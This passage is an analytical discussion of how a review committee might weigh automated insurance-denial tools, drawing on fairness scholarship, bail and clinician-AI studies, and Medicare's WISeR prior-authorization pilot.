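Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use credit card fraud as an example of automation that raises little concern. The software banks use to spot stolen cards makes mistakes, but in the United States a cardholder's liability is capped at $50 under certain conditions, so the bank pays for most of those mistakes and has a strong incentive to find them.

A health plan is in the opposite position. When the invented plan wrongly denies a stay in a nursing facility and the patient doesn't appeal, the plan keeps about $16,000 and the family bears the loss. The plan is best placed to find the mistake, but it profits from leaving it uncorrected. A clinic that double-books patients because a model predicts they won't come has a milder version of the same conflict of interest.

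To rely on this ground, a committee has to show who pays for each kind of mistake, that those who pay can't easily shift the cost back, and that the operator controls how often the mistake happens. The invented plan's appeal figures help show the second, and a cut-off that the plan or vendor can adjust establishes the third.

An insurer's conflict of interest doesn't prove that its denials are wrong, but it can help a committee decide whose evidence to trust. Insurers will point out that they gain from every denial, whether software or a doctor produced it. If that alone justified a veto, no insurer could review anything, including requests for useless or harmful treatment. Some of the savings may also reach members as lower premiums or extra benefits. Still, a vendor's assurance that wrong denials are rare deserves less trust when its customer profits from them, so the committee can insist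 on an audit by someone who doesn't. Software also makes the conflict easier to act on. Humana had to train its medical directors to deny more care, whereas a company with a scoring tool can change one number.

### Savings that depend on people giving up

The public policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan use the term administrative burden for the demands that dealing with an institution places on people. These are learning costs (finding out that an appeal exists and how to file one), compliance costs (the forms, records and hours on the phone) and psychological costs such as stress. In *Administrative Burdens in Health Policy*, they argue that policymakers create these burdens through how they design and run programs, sometimes without understanding the harm, and that burdens have become a main tool of US health policy.

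Herd and Moynihan wrote about government, and the Roosevelt Institute's *The Full Costs of Our Health Insurance Maze* applies the idea to private insurers. Its author ran into these barriers despite having a doctorate, fluent English and a job that left time for long waits on the phone. *Rationing by Inconvenience* (2024) supports the point with a survey of 1,340 US adults and 110 interviews. Less affluent people and people who underestimated how often appeals succeed were significantly less likely to appeal a denial. Among people who appealed, patients in worse health and Black patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, were less likely to win.

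A plan saves as much when a patient abandons a valid claim as when the plan rightly refuses an invalid one. The committee therefore has to show that the savings depend on patients dropping valid claims, not only that appeals are tiresome. It can do this by recalculating the business case as if everyone with a valid claim had pursued it.

Suppose the hypothetical plan's tool reproduces the current 120 denials a month. The plan reverses 21 of them and saves about $16,000 on each of the other 99, ignoring what it spends on care at home instead.

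| Share of the 98 uncontested denials that were wrong | Monthly savings from correct denials | Monthly savings from valid claims that patients dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | $1,376,000 | $208,000 |
| 95% | $96,000 | $1,488,000 |

If every patient with a valid claim fought for it, the plan would keep 87% of its savings in the first row and 6% in the second. In the second row, the tool would save money mainly by wearing people out, whatever its designers intended.

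Economists have a serious argument for making doctors do paperwork. If a doctor has to fill out a form before a patient can get an expensive drug, she will probably fill it out when she thinks the drug matters and skip it when a cheaper one would do. This sorts patients by need without anyone having to judge each case. Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024), in *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, tested this on low-income people in Medicare's drug program, many of whom the government assigns to insurance plans at random. They compared people in the same region and year whose plans did or did not require prior authorization for the same drug. The requirement cut use of the drug by 26.9%. Across the program, prior authorization saved about $96 per person per year in drug spending and cost about $10 in paperwork.

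But about half of the people whom the requirement deterred got no related drug. Brot and colleagues used people's responses to prices to estimate what the lost drugs were worth to patients. If the requirement screened out the patients who valued the drugs least, the loss was about $56 per person per year, less than the $86 in savings left after paperwork costs. If it screened out patients at random, the loss was about $207. Whether the requirement was worthwhile therefore depends on which patients gave up, and the health results were too imprecise to tell.

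The evidence also comes from a different setting, drug authorization, where doctors fill out the forms. The work of appealing a denied nursing stay often falls on a patient who has just left surgery, or on her daughter. Brot and colleagues note that research on burdens placed directly on beneficiaries has tended to find that such burdens screen out the people who would benefit most. They also calculated that requiring authorization for every drug would cost more in paperwork than it saved. Software that makes reviews cheaper for the insurer, but not for the doctor, could tempt an insurer to require authorization that widely.

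### A judgment of one's own case

A US state once used an automated assessment to decide how much caregiver help sick and disabled people should get. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan recount that an assessor answered a question about foot problems by recording that one person had none, because the person was an amputee. Any caseworker free to use their own judgment would have seen that the answer was absurd, but the form had no place for that judgment.

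The argument from cases like this one is that an organization with power over something important owes people reasons specific enough to dispute and a chance to present the facts that matter. The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg points out that institutions demand reasons from officials because officials are inscrutable and prone to bias. She concludes that when people defend opaque software by saying that human minds are opaque too, as they often do, they are giving an argument for demanding reasons from software as well.

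For Medicare Advantage, the CMS memo already requires plans to consider the individual patient. A value committee can still refuse a system if the process satisfies the memo on paper but nobody really considers the patient's argument. To show this, the committee could take 20 recent denial letters and ask an outside physician what evidence would reverse each one. If the physician can't tell from the letters, the patients can't either. The committee could also check whether the plan's reviewers ever change their minds after talking to the treating doctor.

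The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues that nobody can judge an individual without generalizing, a difficulty that people who demand individual treatment tend to overlook. A car insurer charges the owner of a red sports car more because such cars crash more often, even if this owner drives very well. If he installs a device that records his driving, the insurer still has to compare his record with those of other drivers. A doctor who says that a patient will manage at home is relying on patients she has seen before.

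So the demand can't be for a judgment free of generalizations, but it can be for the decision-maker to consider relevant facts that the person can easily supply. Schauer would excuse a decision-maker from collecting information that costs more than it is worth. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reply that organizations usually count only their own costs and benefits here. For the invented plan, calling a hospital physician costs little compared with a $16,000 stay, and the patient would value the call more than the plan does.

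Risk scores in criminal justice can be harder to contest. If a judge jails a defendant because people like him often reoffend, the defendant may have no fact to offer in reply, since the prediction concerns something he hasn't done. Narayanan describes, without endorsing, the worry that this fails to treat the defendant as a responsible agent. Lawmakers have sometimes limited the use of accurate predictions for a related reason. Many US states restrict how far car insurers can count events such as the death of a spouse against a customer, even when these events make a claim more likely.

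### Accurate predictions for a bad purpose

A committee can test a tool's aim by imagining that it predicted perfectly. Members who would like the perfect version better are probably objecting to the tool's mistakes, but if they would like it less, the aim is the problem. The appeal-prediction tool that UnitedHealthcare employees discussed could fail this test, because a perfect version would let an insurer correct only the wrongful denials it was about to lose on appeal.

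Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn against confusing a bad goal with a badly chosen target variable. Changing the target variable fixes the care-management score if the hospital wanted to find its sickest patients, but not if it wanted to cut its costs.

The committee therefore needs evidence about the tool's purpose, which technical documents rarely contain. Besides the business case, it can ask how managers will measure the tool's success and what alternatives, if any, the company rejected and why.

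When the committee objects to a system's aim, it can limit itself to aims that the plan couldn't state openly to its members. This limit answers managers who object that controlling costs is a proper aim, since money spent on an unneeded stay isn't available for anything else. It also answers the complaints that nobody appointed the committee to run the company and that a suspicious reader can find a bad motive in almost any slide. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan ask for something close to this when they say that a decision-maker should be able to explain how its target relates to goals that everyone involved can agree on. For example, a plan can tell members that it refuses stays Medicare doesn't cover, but it can't comfortably say that it will re-examine only the denials it expects them to fight.

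### The same answer every time

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a coach who picks a track team by the color of the runners' sneakers. The rule is silly, but a runner he rejects can try another team. If every coach in the country used the same rule, a fast runner in the wrong shoes would never race. They draw on the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who distinguish decisions that are arbitrary because they are inconsistent from those that are arbitrary because no good reason supports them. Software removes the inconsistency, but it can apply the same bad reason to everyone.

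Suppose three reviewers each wrongly refuse 10% of valid requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 in 1,000 patients with valid requests would be refused by all three. If all three follow the same software, 100 in 1,000 would be. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but with shared software the same patients are refused every time. Real reviewers fall somewhere in between, because they share guidelines and training.

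Patients in Medicare Advantage can't easily avoid a shared rule by changing plans. KFF reports that in 2026, 95% of enrollees are in plans that require prior authorization for nursing-facility stays, and naviHealth handled half of the requests that HHS OIG reviewed. HHS OIG also found that insurers and their contractors denied 40% of requests for skilled care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% from everyone else. A shared rule might explain that gap, but nobody has shown that it does.

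A committee that relies on this ground must show that the same system, or systems trained on much the same data, will decide at several points where a person might otherwise get a different answer. It must also show that something important is at stake. Being shut out of every nursing facility is much worse than never seeing a certain advertisement.

Defenders of automation can rightly say that fairness requires consistency in the first decision, since a patient's recovery shouldn't depend on which nurse opens her file, and that a company can correct a uniform mistake everywhere at once. But the purpose of an appeal is to have someone else look at the case, and it loses much of its value if that person starts from the same summary and recommendation. Disagreement between reviewers also helps a company discover that a rule is wrong. The plan could meet most of the objection by having its appeal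 reviewers work without the software. Where several models are equally accurate, it could also choose among them at random for each case, so that the same error doesn't always fall on the same person.

### Consent and refusal

Stone and Mittelstadt ask what entitles anyone to use an automated system to exercise power over others. They consider three answers from political philosophy, which are that people consented to it, that everyone could accept its reasons, and that a democratic process authorized it. They find that consent often fails because people seldom understand these systems and can rarely avoid them. They doubt that reasons acceptable to everyone would settle many of the practical questions, and they are cautiously hopeful about democratic authorization. They expect different answers to suit different systems.

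Stone and Mittelstadt accept that an organization may use a new tool, without new permission, to exercise a power it already holds legitimately, and a Medicare Advantage plan has legal authority to decide coverage. Permission becomes an issue when the tool brings a new party into the decision or changes what the decision-maker can do. COMPAS gave Northpointe influence over pretrial detention that had belonged to the state. Similarly, a vendor that sets the cut-off in the invented plan's tool would be making coverage policy for members who have never heard of it. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disagrees, arguing that AI creates no new need for authorization when officials use it inside systems that are already coercive, or when it doesn't make the coercion more pervasive. Stone and Mittelstadt answer that the test is whether the relationship has changed, even if the amount of coercion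 hasn't.

The committee would have to identify what has changed, who could have agreed to it, and what the plan told them. UnitedHealthcare promised members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about their care, so members who enrolled on those terms hadn't agreed to anything else. If nobody asked the members, the committee can have the plan ask them.

An outright refusal is harder to interpret. People often oppose being checked, and if they could always prevent it, welfare offices could not look for fraud and insurers could not review claims. Taxpayers and other insurance members have interests too. The committee should therefore consider the reasons for a refusal. Amsterdam's Participation Council said that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when so few applications were fraudulent, an argument the city could have answered. When the people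 a tool would judge give a reason like this, the operator should have to rebut it and not just record that a consultation took place.

### Against predictive optimization

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues against a whole class of tools, those that use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, where someone then makes a decision about that individual based on the prediction. This definition excludes software that applies handwritten eligibility rules and software that learns to grade essays by copying human graders.

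Their opening example is an imaginary state that replaces the minimum driving age with a model predicting each applicant's accident risk. At first, deaths fall. But the model favors wealthy neighborhoods, families move to improve their children's scores, and teenagers who pass start to drive recklessly because they believe they are safe. They think most real uses are no better, and that people have grown used to them.

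*Against Predictive Optimization* draws on a search of 387 articles, reports and web pages that found 47 possible examples. It studies eight of them in detail, including COMPAS and Optum's care-management score, and checks each for seven flaws that it argues better engineering can't remove. The last column below checks a tool that predicts how long patients will stay in a nursing facility for the same flaws.

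| Flaw | Example from Wang and colleagues | A tool that predicts nursing-facility stays |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Setting bail higher can make reoffending more likely | A predicted stay of 17 days doesn't show how the patient would do at home on day 18 |
| The target isn't what people care about | Re-arrest stands in for crime | Some past stays ended because an insurer stopped paying |
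| The training data don't match the people judged | Some courts use a score where violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data | Past patients may have had more help at home |
| Some events are hard to predict | A sepsis tool scored 0.63 on a ranking measure, after its maker had claimed 0.76 to 0.83 | Nobody knows on admission who will fall in the second week |
| Performance differs between groups | Calibrated scores produce unequal false alarms when groups' underlying rates differ | Patients who live alone may need longer than the estimate |
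| A real right to contest decisions uses up the savings | None of the eight systems offered a satisfactory one | Explaining each estimate to a family takes staff time |
| People adapt to the score | A proposed kidney-allocation score would have discouraged patients from protecting their kidneys | Facilities may write notes to suit the model |

Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate". They argue that a developer or user should have to show how a system avoids the flaws before going ahead, and they offer 27 questions to help with this. Until now, civil rights groups and journalists have had to prove harm afterward. In the journal version (Wang and colleagues, 2024), the abstract's main claim became that these concerns cause the method to "fail on its own terms", a phrase the draft had also used.

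The evidence is less conclusive than the summary suggests. Of the 56 combinations of system and flaw, more than half rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, including all seven for a life-insurance score. Wang and colleagues attribute many of these gaps to company secrecy, which is plausible, but the evidence remains incomplete. They also drew the flaws from past controversies and looked for them in eight prominent systems, which can show that the flaws recur but not how often less prominent tools lack them.

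A committee can accept the shift in the burden of proof without accepting that nearly all such tools are illegitimate. Wang and colleagues vary the burden with the case. They would require little justification from a travel agency that predicts who might want a vacation. They would require more when the decision-maker is a government, when people can't avoid the decision, when the consequences are severe, or when the system imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. A tool for denying nursing care should face close to the heaviest burden, even at a private company, because a patient in a hospital bed can hardly shop around.

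The argument doesn't fit the invented plan's tool exactly, because that tool learned to copy the judgment of the plan's reviewers, not to predict a future event. A length-of-stay tool like nH Predict would fall within the definition to the extent that its estimates drive coverage decisions, and UnitedHealth denies that they do. For tools that copy people, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan offer a broader basis for refusal. They don't reject all automation, but they expect any organization that makes consequential decisions to justify its scheme. They also warn that software can match human decisions closely while relying on criteria that would alarm the humans, as when an essay grader rewards long words.

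Jon Kleinberg and colleagues defend prediction by pointing to decisions that need only a forecast. Whether to carry an umbrella depends on whether it will rain, and carrying one doesn't change the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no problem of this kind in their review. Decisions about nursing stays need more than a forecast, because the plan has to know how a patient would do in a facility and how she would do at home, and it will observe only one of these outcomes.

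The other defense compares models with the rules they replace. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang found that housing authorities gave veterans priority over households with crushing rents, and rarely explained why. Helping those households seems closer to the program's purpose. Choosing a target for a model would at least have forced officials to say what they wanted. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan concede this advantage and acknowledge that a small gain in accuracy can matter a great deal, for example if it prevents a child protection agency from wrongly placing some children in foster care. Wang and colleagues add that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including switching it off, would cause serious harm.

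*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) is less adversarial and gives developers questions for deciding whether a prediction task is justified. Stone and Mittelstadt say that both Wang and colleagues and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan confuse legitimacy with qualities such as accuracy and fairness. If they are right, a vendor could answer all 27 questions perfectly and still have no right to decide. A later essay by Narayanan comes closer to their view. It describes hiring software that scored the same video interview higher after someone digitally added a bookshelf to the background. He argues that such software would demean applicants by making them perform for a machine, even if it treated every race alike.

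### Grounds that can stand alone

An objection can by itself justify refusing a system if the operator couldn't remove the objection without giving up its purpose in using the tool. If the operator could remove the objection by changing how people use the tool, the objection supports refusal but isn't enough on its own.

| Ground | Enough for a refusal alone? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The aim is wrong | Yes | Better predictions make it worse |
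| Savings depend on people giving up | Yes, if most of the savings would disappear once people pursued their valid claims | Removing the hassle removes the reason to buy the tool |
| Nobody judges the person's own case | Only if nothing the person could say would change the result | Otherwise, a reviewer with enough time and authority can listen |
| The operator gains from errors that fall on others | No | The conflict exists without software, but it justifies asking for independent evidence |
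| One rule decides every time | No, unless people have nowhere else to go | An independent second look meets most of the objection |
| Nobody asked the people affected, or they said no | Usually not | The operator can ask them, or answer their reasons |

These verdicts assume that the operator will cooperate. If the invented plan will not pay for an independent audit, or insists that its appeal reviewers see the software's recommendation, it has rejected the remedy, and a ground that only added weight to the case for refusal becomes reason enough to refuse.

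The member who opposes the plan's tool raised two of these grounds at the start, when she said that its mistakes would fall on patients who rarely appeal. If the audit finds that 13 of every 100 denials are wrong, most of the plan's savings come from stays that Medicare wouldn't cover, so she can't fairly say that the tool saves money by wearing people out. She can still say that the plan profits from about 13 abandoned claims a month and has no financial reason to look for them. If the audit finds that 80 of every 100 are wrong, nearly four-fifths of the savings come from valid claims that patients dropped, and she needs no other ground for refusing the tool.

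## Choosing between refusal, conditions and approval

A committee with good grounds for objecting can approve part of the system, approve it for six months, or approve it in a form that removes the objection, instead of refusing it outright. To choose well, its members need a realistic idea of what will happen to patients if they refuse.

### What happens without the system

If the invented plan's committee refuses the tool, the plan's reviewers will go on denying 120 nursing-facility requests a month. Suppose, as before, that an audit finds 13 in every 100 uncontested denials wrong. About 34 of the 120 are then mistakes, made up of the 21 that the plan reverses on appeal and about 13 of the 98 that nobody contests. A tool that led to 20 wrong denials a month would be far from ideal but still much better than the reviewers. The comparison has to use this plan's own record because insurers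 differ so much. A KFF analysis found that their denial rates in 2025 ranged from 2% to 25% (Hughes, 2026, *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows*).

People make plenty of these mistakes without AI. The inspector general's 2022 study, the source of the 13% estimate for prior authorization, also found that 18% of the bills insurers refused to pay after treatment met both Medicare's coverage rules and the insurers' own billing rules. Most of those errors happened because a person overlooked a document or because the claims system wasn't programmed correctly. The study doesn't measure human judgment alone, though, and its baseline may already include some predictive software, because Humana had been working with naviHealth for about two years by June 2019.

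Research on bail suggests how large the errors in a human baseline can be. For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on New York City arrests to predict who would miss a court date, the risk that judges had to consider under state law. Because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, they compared lenient judges with strict ones to check whether the model could identify the additional people whom the strict judges should have jailed. In their simulation, the model cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without raising the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more missed dates.

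*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Eli Ben-Michael, James Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports less encouraging results from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomized whether the judge saw a risk score. Seeing the score did not make bail decisions significantly more accurate, and following the score alone would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. The Wisconsin score was a simple points system, so the trial doesn't refute the New York result, but a vendor still can't cite the New York result as evidence for a different tool.

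Committee members also bring their own biases. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched a statistical model make mistakes were less willing to bet on its forecasts over a person's, even when they had seen it beat the person. By contrast, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Both results make sense if people trust software until they see it fail. A committee that has just heard about one patient whom the tool wrongly refused is therefore in a poor position to judge it. The chair could show members 20 mistakes, ten by the tool and ten by reviewers, without saying which are which.

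If the tool would lead to 20 wrong denials a month instead of 34, a veto would leave 14 more patients a month wrongly denied a stay that Medicare covers, and they would have to appeal or go without it. Patients whom the tool would have approved at once would also keep waiting in hospital. The plan and the vendor would lose money too, but they can argue their case before the committee. The 14 patients can't, because they will never know that a different procedure would have approved them. If the committee instead wrongly approves a tool, the patients harmed are eventually identified, and lawyers and reporters get involved.

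The insurer can show the committee these hidden losses from refusing the tool by running it silently for three months. Reviewers would decide every case without seeing its output, and outside physicians would then judge the cases on which the tool and the reviewers disagreed. No patient would be exposed to the tool's mistakes. However, this comparison can't justify approving a tool whose aim is wrong.

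### The range of choices

A committee can approve a system outright, refuse it, or choose one of several kinds of conditional approval. Conditional approval permits use of the system within stated limits and sets a date or event that reopens the decision. The table lists the choices from mildest to most severe.

| Choice | When it fits | Example from the invented plan |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | No objection remains once the facts are in | Software that checks whether a request includes the hospital's notes |
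| Approve with monitoring | The known errors are tolerable, and the plan would notice and correct a rise | The tool as submitted, if the audit found hardly any wrong denials |
| Narrow the use | The objection applies only to some patients or decisions | Leave out people who already live in nursing homes |
| Approve-only use | The harm comes from denials and most of the benefit from fast approvals | The tool clears plain cases and passes on the rest without comment |
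| Time-limited pilot | A missing fact could change the vote, and the plan can repair mistakes made meanwhile | Six months, with an outside doctor checking each denial before the patient leaves hospital |
| Redesign | The aim is acceptable but the target, the cut-off or the payment terms are not | Retrain the tool on cases that independent doctors have relabeled |
| Refuse | The aim is wrong, or no condition would remove the objection in practice | A tool whose savings come mostly from valid claims that patients drop |

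Monitoring should track a number that would change if the harm occurred. UnitedHealthcare's overall denial rate barely changed while its post-acute rate more than doubled, so the invented plan should count nursing-facility denials separately. It should also set a threshold that chance alone would seldom exceed. With 1,000 requests a month and a 12% denial rate, the count would exceed 140 about once in 40 months even if nothing had changed, so a count above 140 is a reasonable signal to suspend the tool and investigate. The count would not detect a tool that denied the wrong 120 people, so the plan would still have to repeat the audit.

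A pilot is a good choice only if the health plan can undo what happens during it. Ending the pilot won't heal a patient who went home too early and broke her other hip. That is why the table includes an outside doctor, who would have to act within a day or two. The health plan must also be able to stop the pilot. Amsterdam could end its Smart Check pilot because its caseworkers were still there to take over.

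Requiring a redesign can sound milder than refusal but have the same effect, since a vendor may decide that one customer's objection doesn't justify building a new model. The committee should say what would have to change and who will check it. Otherwise the plan may resubmit the same tool with only its documentation changed.

### Approve-only use at the invented plan

Approve-only use suits prior authorization because insurers approve most requests. *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) reports that some Medicare Advantage insurers told CMS their technology allows almost instant approval of services with clear criteria. Since January 2026, most public plans have had to decide urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven days (Undark, 2026). Immediate approval can therefore save a patient several days.

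At 20 minutes a file, the hypothetical plan's staff spend about 333 hours a month reviewing 1,000 requests. If the software approves 700 and passes the other 300 to staff without a recommendation, review takes 100 hours and only staff can initiate a denial. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the 300 will include the hardest files. At 30 minutes each, they would take 150 hours.

The software can influence reviewers even when it makes no recommendation. Before it was introduced, reviewers denied 120 of every 1,000 files, or 12%. If the software clears 700 of those files, all of which reviewers would have approved, the same 120 denials are now among the remaining 300, or 40%. Reviewers will soon learn that the software did not approve any file they see, and may read each one with that in mind.

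The plan could reduce this by mixing 100 of the 700 cleared files back into the queue at random, unmarked. It would already have approved those 100 requests and would honor the approvals whatever the reviewers decided, so no patient would wait. Reviewing the queue would take 133 hours, and denials would make up 30% of the queue or slightly more. The plan would also learn how often its reviewers would have refused a request that the software approved, and could ask outside physicians whether the reviewer or the software was right.

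Approve-only use does nothing by itself about the wrong denials that people already make. Whether those denials fall depends on how the plan uses the 200 hours it still saves. With all 333 hours, reviewers could spend 50 minutes on each of the 400 files. But the plan could also cut staff or require authorization for more kinds of care, and Mello and colleagues worry that cheaper reviews will "supercharge a flawed process". The condition should therefore specify how the plan will use the hours. Mello and colleagues also want insurers to attest that AI is handling only straightforward approvals, and that no AI summary or recommendation reaches the professional who reads a complex case. The second requirement matters as much as the first, because a tool that never recommends denial can still write a summary that leaves out the patient's fall.

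### When a clinician must make every denial

The most common condition is that a clinician must make, or at least review, every denial. In Medicare Advantage, a health care professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. KFF notes that Medicaid's rules for private plans require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make these decisions, though the rules don't mention AI. In 2025, many insurers voluntarily pledged to have medical professionals review clinical denials.

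A growing number of states have added their own rules. Some, like Illinois, specify who may deny care. Alabama requires insurers that use AI for prior authorization to base decisions on the patient's clinical history and circumstances. Utah requires insurers to disclose their use of AI, California requires them to assess their tools periodically, and Washington requires them to apply the tools without discriminating. The Texas insurance commissioner may inspect an automated system at any time. These laws mostly cover judgments of medical necessity, so they may not apply when an insurer refuses care because the plan excludes it. At least 25 states have also issued guidance based on a 2023 model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which expects insurers to follow existing law when AI supports a decision.

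Self-funded employer plans are mostly exempt from the state rules. Federal law requires them to give claims a "full and fair" review, but the Labor Department has not explained how this applies to AI. The department did sue a large claims administrator for allegedly denying claims in bulk without evaluating each one, and the administrator settled by paying into a fund for patients.

A committee that wants a clinician to decide should write that requirement into its own approval, because the federal government could override the state rules. Republicans in Congress tried and failed to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025. That December, an executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Trump administration's 2026 framework asks Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws while keeping general consumer protection, and KFF considers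 it unclear which category the insurance rules would fall into.

Whether clinician review protects patients depends on what clinicians do when the software is wrong. Sarah Jabbour, David Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, with 457 hospital clinicians and written cases of patients in respiratory failure. Without help, the clinicians diagnosed 73% correctly. A good model raised this by about 3 percentage points, while a deliberately biased one lowered it by about 11. Showing them an explanation of the biased model's reasoning did not significantly reduce this loss.

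Clinicians who ignore software don't always do better. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges who could overrule a risk score. When they did, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the rest did better. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks. Adding human review doesn't reliably fix a bad system. In 2022, Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that such rules can make matters worse by lending legitimacy to flawed tools.

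None of these studies tested insurance reviewers, who have their own incentives and far more files. The closest evidence comes from a Washington Post analysis of Medicare's WISeR pilot in Texas, which AASM, the professional society for sleep medicine, summarizes. The first decisions approved 62% of requests, and approvals reached 84% after human review. If both figures describe the same requests, people reversed more than half of the initial refusals, so they were not simply accepting the first decisions. In that case, the first decision was also wrong, or made without complete paperwork, for about one request in five.

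The invented plan could test its reviewers on 80 closed cases that independent physicians agree it should have approved. Two reviewers would judge each case, and one of them would also see a false recommendation to deny. Suppose reviewers wrongly deny 4 of the 80 without the recommendation and 20 with it. Their signatures would then offer much less protection than the law assumes. If the figures were 4 and 5, the committee could reasonably let the tool make recommendations and rely on the plan's doctors to review them.

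### Medicare's WISeR pilot

On January 1, 2026, CMS began testing most of these conditions together. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, brings prior authorization to 13 kinds of service in traditional Medicare, which had rarely used it. The pilot covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In each state, one technology company reviews requests with AI and clinicians. Doctors may skip the request, but Medicare then holds their claim until the company has reviewed it.

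The government has a serious case for the pilot. The procedures it covers include steroid injections into the spine, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis, which can hurt patients who don't need them. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the pilot applies existing coverage rules, leaves out emergency care and aims for automatic approval wherever possible. A clinician must review every denial. Doctors can resubmit a request any number of times, ask to speak to a clinician with relevant expertise, and appeal once Medicare denies the claim. Without the pilot, patients would keep having some useless procedures at Medicare's expense.

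The payment terms work against these protections. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit agency, points out that Medicare's ordinary contractors receive the cost of their reviews, whereas WISeR companies receive a share of the spending they avert. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives the formula for each denial that stands:

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

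The benchmark is what Medicare usually pays for the service in that area. The discount is the share of such claims that Medicare already denied as unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier is 100% for a company that scores at least 85 out of 100 on measures such as accuracy and speed, 95% for a score of 60 to 84, and 90% for anything lower.

For a service with a benchmark of $4,000 and a discount of 10%, a company with a good score earns $900 for each denial, and one with the worst score earns $810. A company with a good score that makes 900 correct denials therefore earns $810,000. It would earn the same amount if it added 100 wrong denials that nobody overturned and fell to the worst score, and each further wrong denial that stood would add $810. The quality penalty can therefore discourage a modest number of wrong denials, but not a large number.

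CMS also relies on other deterrents. A company gets nothing if the doctor wins on resubmission within 120 days or on appeal, and it bears the cost of processing every resubmission. CMS can also withhold payment or remove the company from the pilot, according to its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. But the first two deterrents depend on a doctor or patient persisting, so they offer the least protection in the cases that worried the invented plan's committee member.

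The first months went badly. In New Jersey, 459 requests were awaiting a decision letter by February 6, some for 23 days, though the limit was three. CMS wrote on February 27 that the Arizona company had sent no decision letters. Ohio's online portal missed its January opening date and then an extended one. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, describes the letters CMS sent to four of the six companies. The New Jersey and Arizona companies mostly blamed a rushed start. Hanson adds that the CMS letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care.

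Much of this came out because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for the records, according to *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026). One request went unanswered for 83 days. EFF also found that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix, the Washington company, denied more than it approved. The high denial rates could mean that these services are overused, but nobody has published an audit of the denials that would show it.

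About a month before the launch, the Ohio company, Innovaccer, warned CMS that its software was unfinished and said it would approve every request until the software was ready. That was a sensible fallback because it put the burden of the delay on Medicare rather than on patients, but it didn't fully work. In March, doctors in Ohio still described patients in pain waiting for an answer, and one reported waiting more than six weeks for the tracking number that Medicare requires.

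Even an approval can burden a patient. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher, drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City for back injections. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reports that Curry made the trip once only to learn that he needed approval, and again to get the injection, ten hours of driving in all. A system that monitored only denials would count his case as a success.

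The pilot reduced the use of these services. A study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, published in JAMA in October, compared the six states with others. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarizes the result as a relative fall of about 15% in spinal steroid injections and about 20% in the other targeted services over six months. Services that CMS had planned to include but never did showed no significant change, which suggests that the pilot caused the drop. The effect was weaker in the second quarter than in the first. The government's case depends most on whether patients needed the care they went without, and the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use of services* notes that the study can't determine this.

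Medicare can also save this money without WISeR. Most of the spending on the selected services went to skin substitutes for wounds, and it had grown mainly because prices rose. Prior authorization has no direct effect on prices, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*. CMS changed how it pays for skin substitutes nationwide on the day WISeR began, and expects that change to cut spending on them by nearly 90% in 2026. A value committee should therefore compare WISeR with Medicare after the payment change, when there is much less left to save.

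CMS has since loosened and narrowed the pilot. It postponed two services in April "to allow additional time for operational readiness", according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. It also introduced an exemption, starting in Washington in July, for doctors who get at least 90% of ten or more requests approved, as National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) describes. Chance matters a good deal with so few requests, since a doctor whose requests each have an 84% chance of approval would get at least nine of ten approved about half the time.

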